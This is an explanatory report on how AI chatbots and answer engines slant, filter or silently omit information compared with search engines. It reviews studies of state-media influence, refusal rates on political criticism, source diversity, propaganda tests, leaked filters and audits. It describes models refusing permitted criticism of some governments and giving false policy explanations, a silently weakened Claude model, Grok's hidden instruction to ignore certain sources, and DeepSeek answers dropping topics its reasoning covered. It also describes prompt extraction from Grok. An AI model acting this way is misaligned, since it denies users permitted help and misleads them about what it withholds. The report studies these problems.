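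The researchers compared two collections of Chinese news with about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. One news collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. The researchers counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying.

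About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. A fairer comparison, which also counted Wikipedia text copied to other sites, reduced the ratio to about 12. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matching text ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copies in place.

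CulturaX is public, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training text. To check whether their models were trained on the same material, Waight and colleagues gave five of them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state media or copies of it.

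The researchers tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, a small open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other Chinese news about similar subjects, and a third on general Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect.

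After training each copy of Llama 2 on 64,000 articles, the researchers asked the copies and the original model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original and the copy trained on general web text answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no and called China a democratic country.

This experiment shows that training on state media can slant a model's answers, but the effect is probably smaller in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. A developer would normally mix such articles with trillions of words from other sources.

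### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so they tested whether the language of a question affected the answer. A model's answer tends to draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media influences a model, its answers about China's government should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

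Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that reviewers couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants picked the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, when it was about other subjects.

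The researchers repeated the comparison with more models, using another model as the reviewer. The answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. They also tested the models on messages real people had written about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 to ChatGPT and 130 on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

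These percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but not by how much. An answer with a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as one that denies a massacre. The Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives a typical example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

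One objection is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government influence. To test whether press control made a difference, the researchers studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries in English and in the local language. For countries with little press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, the difference was small or reversed.

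This is hard to explain by patriotism alone, which presumably exists in countries with a free press too. But it is still a correlation, and countries that control the press differ from others in many ways, including how much web text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study of theirs settles the question, but together the studies are strong evidence that controlled media affects how models describe governments.

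The evidence about omissions is weaker. The reviewers didn't distinguish between answers that were favourable because they added praise and answers that were favourable because they left out a crime. The researchers also measured the text that a government adds to the web, not the text it removes, which may matter more for an event such as the port strike. According to Pan and Xu, decades of censorship have left little about protests and similar events in the Chinese web text that developers use for training. If the country with the port had censored its press in the same way, a resident asking in the local language might get the ministry's account, while a foreigner asking in English might learn about the deaths. Nobody has tested this directly.

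### Did governments intend this?

China's government certainly intends to influence people who read its newspapers, but it may not have meant to influence American chatbots. In a post for the political science site Good Authority, members of the research team wrote that they had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to do so. In the Nature article, they described the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". They expect governments to try in future, if they haven't already.

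This kind of influence doesn't fit neatly into suppression, caution or accident, because officials deliberately control the press, but the AI company only collects what is available and nobody there has to agree to favour the government. State media also tends to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to block AI companies. A developer that gathers whatever it can get cheaply may therefore collect too much of the government's account and too little independent reporting.

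Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist who wasn't involved in the research, told Tang that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent sources. The port search, which returned the ministry's statement and three paraphrases of it, had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

### The results on newer models

Most of the Nature tests of commercial models were run between November 2023 and February 2025, so the models were old when the article appeared. Messing, one of the researchers, described a repeat of the main tests on newer models. All of the newer models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed phrases from state media much more often than the older models, although larger models generally memorise more of everything.

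The pattern also held across 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The pattern was therefore very consistent, but the correlation doesn't measure how much the answers differed.

Messing also compared nine models while keeping the language the same. He had an AI reviewer pick the more favourable of two models' answers about China, and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. This method gives each model a score s and estimates the chance that model A's answer will be judged more favourable than model B's as s_A/(s_A + s_B). A model with a score of 4 should therefore be judged more favourable than one with a score of 1 in 80% of comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its English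 answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

Asking in English may therefore reduce the slant in an American model but have little effect on a Chinese one, probably because training text is only one influence on DeepSeek, whose developer also has to satisfy the Chinese regulator.

### Requests to criticise a government

The Oversight Board's finding that Claude would criticise some leaders but not others comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026, the researchers sent requests in English from Australia to ten models from six companies.

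The researchers used seven requests. Two asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two asked the model to justify violence or to write a limerick about it. They made each request five times about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten places. Across the ten models, this came to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response.

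On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Results varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals about freer places | Refusals about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
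| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The figures for individual models call for some caution because some of them conflict. Gemini 3 Flash has an overall refusal rate of zero, but a separate table about Taiwan gives it a rate of 25%, and some other models have similar inconsistencies. The overall difference doesn't depend on any one model. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places (plausible range 2.8 to 27).

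A model's country of origin did not predict the results well. DeepSeek-R1 refused about as often as Meta's Llama, and less often than Claude. Google's two models behaved very differently, so the choice of model may matter more than the choice of company.

Local law doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer the researchers requested criticizing Turkey's president, although Turkey punishes such criticism, but they usually refused to make one about the king of Thailand. Perhaps the models learned which subjects people treat as dangerous, and those subjects only partly match what the law forbids.

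Some refusals did mention the law. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, even though the request came from Australia. Other models claimed to have a policy against criticising any world leader, but criticised Donald Trump when asked. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause. These explanations could still mislead users into believing that the stated rule applied to everyone.

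### Refusal, slant and the missing test for omission

The flyer and limerick results are mainly about refusals. They also include some quieter failures, because the researchers counted flyers that were neutral or full of praise as refusals. A user who asked for criticism would probably notice the lack of it. The test didn't ask the models to report facts, so it can't show whether a model that refuses to make a flyer criticizing a king would also leave his government's crimes out of a biography.

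The answers to the opinion questions are evidence of slant, but not all in one direction. The models refused 41% of these questions for both the freer and the restrictive places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The second result may not show sympathy for authoritarian governments, because the models often seem to have answered whether protesting was safe instead of whether it was justified. Of the 232 responses behind that result, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 similar responses about freer places.

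DeepSeek's answers about China were a clearer case. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's usable opinions favoured the Chinese authorities, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkey favoured the Turkish authorities, so the model did not favour governments in general.

The researchers turned off the extra safety filters that the hosting services offered and told every model to follow the user's request exactly. People who use the companies' own chatbots may therefore see different refusal rates. The models were fairly recent when tested, but their makers have since released newer ones.

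The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Board member Nicolas Suzor wrote in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the results without any deliberate censorship. The companies have said little in public. Tang received no immediate replies about the Board's findings, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to questions about the Nature article. In August, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a Fortune article, that Meta had declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't responded. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board says the company had no role in the research.

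### Are newer models more open?

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, tested six leading AI systems in February 2024 and again in April 2025. It reports in *That Violates My Policies* that some models had become more open by the second test. That is encouraging, but fewer refusals are incomplete evidence of openness. Wenxiaoyan's results show that a model can answer more questions while still leaving out the facts that would have led it to refuse.

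A more recent test of Chinese models tried to take account of this. On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark covering 967 sensitive topics. According to a Czech news report, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

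Those figures suggest that the problems Pan and Xu found in older Chinese models haven't gone away, but the results aren't directly comparable. Aleph Alpha measured balance, which is a stricter standard than whether an answer contains the key facts. An answer could mention every death at the port and still fail because it defended the police. Another could give the union and the ministry equal space without mentioning that anyone had died.

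## Do chatbots show people less than search engines do?

A search engine can also hide the port shooting by ranking the local newspaper's report fortieth, leaving the page out of its index or removing it after a legal complaint. Critics who compare answer engines with search may therefore be assuming that search was more open than it ever was.

This objection draws on an argument older than chatbots. Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000) that search engines systematically exclude some sites and favour others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. By one estimate, the web then had about 800 million pages. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, no leading search engine had indexed more than a small part of it.

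Indexes are far larger now, but few people look past the top results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that over 97% of clicks go to results on the first page. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a click rate of about 0.63% for Google's second page.

Courts also make search companies remove results. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained that a Google search for his name returned links to two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover debts. In 2014, the European Union's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully.

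The usual reply to the objection is that people may still be able to reach a page after a search engine drops it from some results. In the Spanish case, the notices stayed on the newspaper's website, where anyone with the address could read them, and the ruling covered only searches for the man's name. If a search company dropped the local newspaper's report on the port, the news agency's report might still appear and link to it. A list of results also puts competing accounts next to each other. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, write that under the older arrangement Google picked what to surface but "users chose what to read and whom to trust".

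The reply is only partly convincing, because a page that an answer engine ignores also keeps its address, and many AI answers include links. But readers come across a competing account more easily with a search engine, since the results page shows its headline without a click.

Few people open an AI answer's sources, and AI summaries seem to discourage clicking in general. The Pew browsing study couldn't establish that AI Overviews caused people to click less, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Participants in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when they used Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

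### How many sources an answer cites

Studies disagree about whether AI answers cite fewer sources than a page of search results lists. Zhang and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing in 2025. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real Google searches. Grossman and colleagues compared three Google products on 11,500 queries in December 2025.

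| Study | Sources per AI answer | Results per search page |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.3 on average across six products | 10.3 on average |
| Huang and colleagues | Median of 3 for GPT-4o-mini with web search; average of 7.0 for AI Overviews | 9–10 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Average of 9.2 for AI Overviews and 9.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8 on average |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies were set up. Zhang's team used the public websites, where 38% of Gemini's responses and 82% of Grok's cited no sources. Grossman's team reached Gemini through its API with Google Search switched on, and almost every response had sources. A more recent test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, whose averages ranged from 7.3 to 14.7 sources per response. AI answers can therefore no longer be assumed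 to cite fewer pages, although the reader may see only some of them at first. Google's AI Overviews, for example, display three sources until the user asks for more.

Across many questions, AI products often draw on a wider range of sites than search engines do. In Xu and colleagues' data, the ten most common sites made up 54.5% of ordinary first-page links but only 29.7% of the citations in AI Overviews. Zhang's team found a similar pattern, and 37% of the sites in its data appeared only in AI answers.

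Citing a wide range of sources overall doesn't help every reader equally. Suppose 100 people ask about a port strike in which people died. A search engine shows them all the same ten pages, while an answer engine cites three different pages to each person, or 300 in total. If only one of those 300 pages mentions the deaths, at most one person will learn about them from the sources. That could be enough to start a rumour, but the other 99 would be no better informed.

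The sources also differ a good deal from those in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues divided the number of pages that two systems shared by the total number of distinct pages they returned. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results averaged 0.18, about the score of two ten-page lists with three pages in common. But search engines also differ from one another. On a measure that accounts for ranking, Google's results resembled its AI Overviews (0.23) more than they resembled Bing's results (0.14), so switching from Google to Bing would have changed people's sources at least as much as starting to read AI Overviews.

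Some gaps come from publishers' own decisions. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *The New York Times*, although each had appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages in Gemini. If the news agency that covered the port strike had done the same, Gemini might have found only the ministry's statement and three paraphrases of it.

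Google often shows no AI summary for very recent news. Grossman's team got one for only 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the previous five days. Wording also matters. In Xu's sample of trending searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Someone who typed "port strike" might therefore get a list of reports, while someone who typed "what happened at the port strike" might get a summary.

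### Which news outlets models select

The evidence of narrowing is more direct for news. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest articles on each of 24 subjects, such as the Gaza war, US tariffs and Poland's presidential election.

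| System | Different outlets per subject | Different sites in total |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | 291 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | 117 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 157 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 127 |

The difference from Google News was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini. The result was the same when the researchers adjusted for some models returning fewer articles. The overall pattern also held when they repeated the test with 16 descriptions of the user, varying age, sex, wealth and politics. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that concentrated significantly more of its links on a few outlets.

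The models linked to different kinds of sources. Claude linked more often to governments and campaign groups, including the White House and Human Rights Watch. GPT-4o-mini and Claude linked to somewhat more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini to slightly more left-leaning ones. All three linked less often to *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*.

The models' narrower selection of outlets was not necessarily less reliable. When the researchers used Wikipedia editors' ratings of news sources, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did. With ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, GPT-4o-mini did better than Google News, Claude did slightly worse and Gemini did about the same.

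Google News is a demanding comparison because it is designed to collect articles from many outlets. An ordinary search results page might have shown a number of outlets closer to the models' totals. All three models are also old, and the researchers searched only in English and left out local news, which would matter most for a strike in one port. More importantly, they asked the models for lists of articles rather than written answers. The number of outlets is also only a rough guide to how much a reader could learn, since eleven outlets that disagree may tell a reader more than twenty that carry the same wire report.

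### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the different claims in models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the resulting 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped claims that meant the same thing, so that "police killed three strikers" and "three strikers died when police opened fire" might count as one.

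The researchers didn't simply count the groups, because a claim that appears once in a thousand answers adds little variety in practice. They used a formula from ecology called Hill–Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims about the port equally often, D is 4. If one claim about wages makes up 97% of its claims and three others make up 1% each, D is only about 1.2. A model with twice the D of another is twice as varied on this measure.

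AI answers don't appear to be getting steadily more uniform, since scores for variety rose over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. But search results were still more varied. The researchers typed each topic's name into Google and compared the models with up to 40 of the resulting web pages. The pages averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the best model.

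The true gap is probably larger. A bigger sample of text contains more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples to make them about equally complete. The sample of web pages was often less complete than the models' answers before trimming, so it understates the variety available through search.

Models that worked only from their training scored about 940 on average, and giving them passages from search results added about 660 points. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and repeat the most familiar claims. For five of the eight countries examined, the models' English answers reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. The researchers found no significant difference in the other direction for any country. A strike that only the local press covered in detail would therefore be at a disadvantage.

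These results describe what is available to a large group of people. One person would not ask the same question 200 ways and would rarely read 40 pages. Someone who reads one AI answer might see more claims than someone who opens one web page. The researchers also included only topics with a reasonably good Wikipedia article, so the results may not apply to obscure events.

The variety score also doesn't depend on which claims an answer contains or whether they are true. If a model replaced every mention of the deaths at the port with the date the cranes restarted, its score would stay the same.

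### A test with false stories

Chatbots did better than search in a test of accuracy. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question about each story, along the lines of "did this happen?", and another that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

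In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. NPR scored each chatbot response on whether it began with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled".

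A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story uncritically, so a single sound article, even one near the bottom, was enough for the page to pass.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses (6.7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, which leaves nearly a fifth of their responses muddled. For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

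The summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, although they still debunked most of the stories. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed questions, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

The sample was small. Each story accounted for 12 chatbot responses, so if every chatbot had failed both times on just one story, that alone would have produced as many failures as NPR found. Including Yandex may also have made search look worse, since some of the stories came from Russia. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses contained useful context. Search still failed more than twice as often as the chatbots, even though it had an easy standard to meet.

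The chatbots did much better than in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, when they repeated false claims in 35% of responses. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

The results may have been good partly because people had already done the checking. In a separate study that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Chatbots can also find corrections that an English speaker would miss. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about cases in which a chatbot found and passed on information from the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

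None of this tests for omissions, because each question named the claim at issue. Testing for them would mean asking a more general question, such as what happened at the monastery in June, and checking whether the answer mentioned the Russian shelling.

### Accuracy, variety and completeness

Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true, variety is the number of different claims or sources it offers, and completeness is the share of relevant facts it includes. An answer about the port could score well on accuracy and variety by giving 15 correct facts from eight newspapers, without mentioning the dead. A one-line reply that police had shot three strikers would have little variety, but it would include the most important fact.

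A chatbot that cites sources more often does not necessarily give more accurate answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six models but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 ranked second for citing sources and fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%. Six models are too few to rule out a connection between the two measures. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) also warns against treating an answer's content and its displayed sources as interchangeable.

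Silent omission is a failure of completeness. The variety of sources has some bearing on it, since more independent sources give a missing fact more chances to appear, but accuracy has almost none. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the pages that the overviews cited, and found that the pages supported 89% of the claims. They labelled a claim "omitted" if none of the cited pages mentioned it. Their check couldn't detect the reverse, a silent omission, in which the answer leaves out a fact that the pages contain.

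Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring completeness by comparing AI summaries with the content of the pages they cited. The summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and longer pages. They gave too little space to sources with a negative tone, and under-represented social media and discussion forums by up to 22 percentage points. Early reports of a shooting may well be negative in tone and posted on social media.

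Underusing such material can be good judgement, because posts are often repetitive or wrong. The questions were also mostly about general knowledge, so the same bias may not appear in answers about breaking news, such as a strike. But the summaries also gave readers fewer hints of uncertainty. When GPT-4o-mini had web search, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 2.5% of its text to 1.5%.

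Even this method can detect only what a summary leaves out of the pages it cites, not what retrieval never fetched.

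## How have leaks and audits exposed hidden filtering?

A company that hid the deaths at the port might not keep its filter secret for long. An engineer who worked on it could talk to a reporter, or a user could get the chatbot to repeat its instructions. Even if neither happened, outsiders could keep questioning the model indefinitely. This is a serious objection to the fear of silent omission, and several hidden filters have been exposed in roughly these ways.

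### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, a new version of the chatbot on his social network X. Within about a week, a user asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print every instruction it was following. eWeek reported that the instructions included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

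Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had no part in the change and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dated both the users' reports and xAI's confirmation to 23 February.

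The quick discovery is encouraging because filtering is especially hard to notice when it removes sources before the model writes its answer. But the user could read the instruction because Grok would repeat its system prompt, and Babuschkin argued that this openness meant the system was "working as it should". Users couldn't discover filtering this way if a chatbot kept its instructions private or if its search index lacked the pages. The instruction also protected two of the most famous people in the world on a subject that X users argue about constantly, and a similar instruction about a local police chief abroad might have lasted much longer.

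X users were also the first to notice a second unauthorised change, in May, which made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI then said it would publish the system prompt on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Publishing instructions makes them easier to criticise but doesn't stop a company from writing slanted ones. In July, users accused Grok of leaning right after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

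### A silent limit that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit that users couldn't see. When someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer. For restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic sent users to a less powerful model and told them so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic described the silent limit in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document it published with the model.

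AI researchers spotted the paragraph within hours, and many were furious. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Fable had been withholding technical help rather than facts about events, but the case still shows that a leading AI company was willing to weaken answers without telling users, and that public anger could lead it to reverse that decision.

The critics were reacting to the document, though, and the model had been available too briefly for anyone to know whether they would have found the limit without it. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If so, someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰), and would then have had to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been. AI developers would have triggered it more often. *Thoughts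 on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that after such a hostile reception, companies will impose silent limits without disclosing them at all.

### Leaked files from China

Other disclosures were accidental. In early 2025, Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found data on an unsecured server in China linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) put the total at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. Researchers who examined a small part of the data found articles from 2024, each with instructions for a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort the article into one of 38 categories.

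China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) lists military information, social developments and current affairs as the three categories marked most important. Social developments include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, so a report of police shooting at dockworkers would presumably go there. One real article in the data contained advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

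The instruction in the files only sorts articles, and its stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring". When the researchers pasted it into Baidu's Ernie Bot with an article, the chatbot returned a category label. The files don't show whether anyone deleted the sorted articles, made them harder to find or kept them out of a chatbot's training text, although a sorting system could help with all three. Accounts that describe the files as training material for an AI censor may be right, but they go further than the evidence. The researchers couldn't confirm that Baidu made the dataset or establish whether the company or a regulator chose the categories.

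Later that year, someone leaked hundreds of pages of classified Chinese documents to ABC, the Australian broadcaster. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) described a censorship system that removed references to the 1989 massacre faster and less visibly than before.

Surge AI, a contractor that prepares training data, reportedly gave workers helping to improve Claude's answers a list of websites to use and to avoid, which later leaked. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it. A company might avoid a website because of copyright or poor quality, so the list doesn't show that Claude leaves anything out for political reasons. The leak does show that records of how a company selects material can end up outside the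 company.

### How many people know about the filter?

Apart from the documents that reached ABC, these leaks came more from carelessness than from employees speaking out. The chance that at least one employee will talk depends partly on how many know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, it is almost certain to come out within a year. If five people know, the chance is about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years.

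Traditional online censorship needs a large staff. China Media Project reports that many Chinese platforms employ thousands or tens of thousands of people to meet the government's monitoring demands. AI is taking over some of this work, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, finds that human reviewers still make the final decisions, particularly in ambiguous cases. Many people therefore still know what the censors look for, although those who could go to prison for talking about it are presumably less likely to do so.

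An AI company could hide one event using far fewer people. According to xAI, a single employee changed Grok's instructions without consulting anybody. If a ministry asked an AI company to leave out the port deaths, the request might involve only one executive, one lawyer and one engineer.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

Outsiders can audit a model by testing it systematically, without relying on anyone inside the company to disclose information. DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning, so auditors could compare that reasoning with its final answers.

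*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a study by researchers at the University of Southern California, used 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on every topic. They also asked it about 20 subjects unlikely to trigger censorship, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

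They then counted how many of the words in each topic's name appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

R1 gave no reasoning or answer for 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight produced a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its words. None of the 20 comparison topics had either problem. An audit that counted only errors and blank replies would have missed most of the suppression.

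The 72 answers that scored zero aren't necessarily silent omissions, because a reader may notice that a reply has nothing to do with the question. An answer could also silently omit something and score above zero. If the topic were "port strike shooting" and all three words appeared in the reasoning, an answer about the port and the strike that never mentioned the shooting would score 67.

The researchers' second test came closer to measuring omission. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about specific events, the word "fact" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's in 58 cases, and "transparency" in 52. On broader issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

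This is suggestive, but two models will word the same material differently even without censorship. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "dimension" and "core", which a censor would have no apparent reason to remove. V3 may avoid some of the same facts as R1, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal those omissions.

The method also can't detect an omission that is already in the reasoning. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, yet R1's answers to them closely matched the ones V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. The researchers suggest that R1 may have drifted from the question in both its reasoning and its answer.

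A company can also prevent this kind of audit by hiding the reasoning. The researchers who studied DeepSeek relied on a service sending out more than its final answer, as did Ablove and colleagues, who found blocked text on users' own computers.

### Searching for subjects a model avoids

The DeepSeek researchers started with a list of subjects that China was known to censor. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* describes an attempt to find avoided subjects without a list. The software begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and gets the model to name related subjects. It tests which of these the model refuses to help with, then repeats the process starting from the refused subjects.

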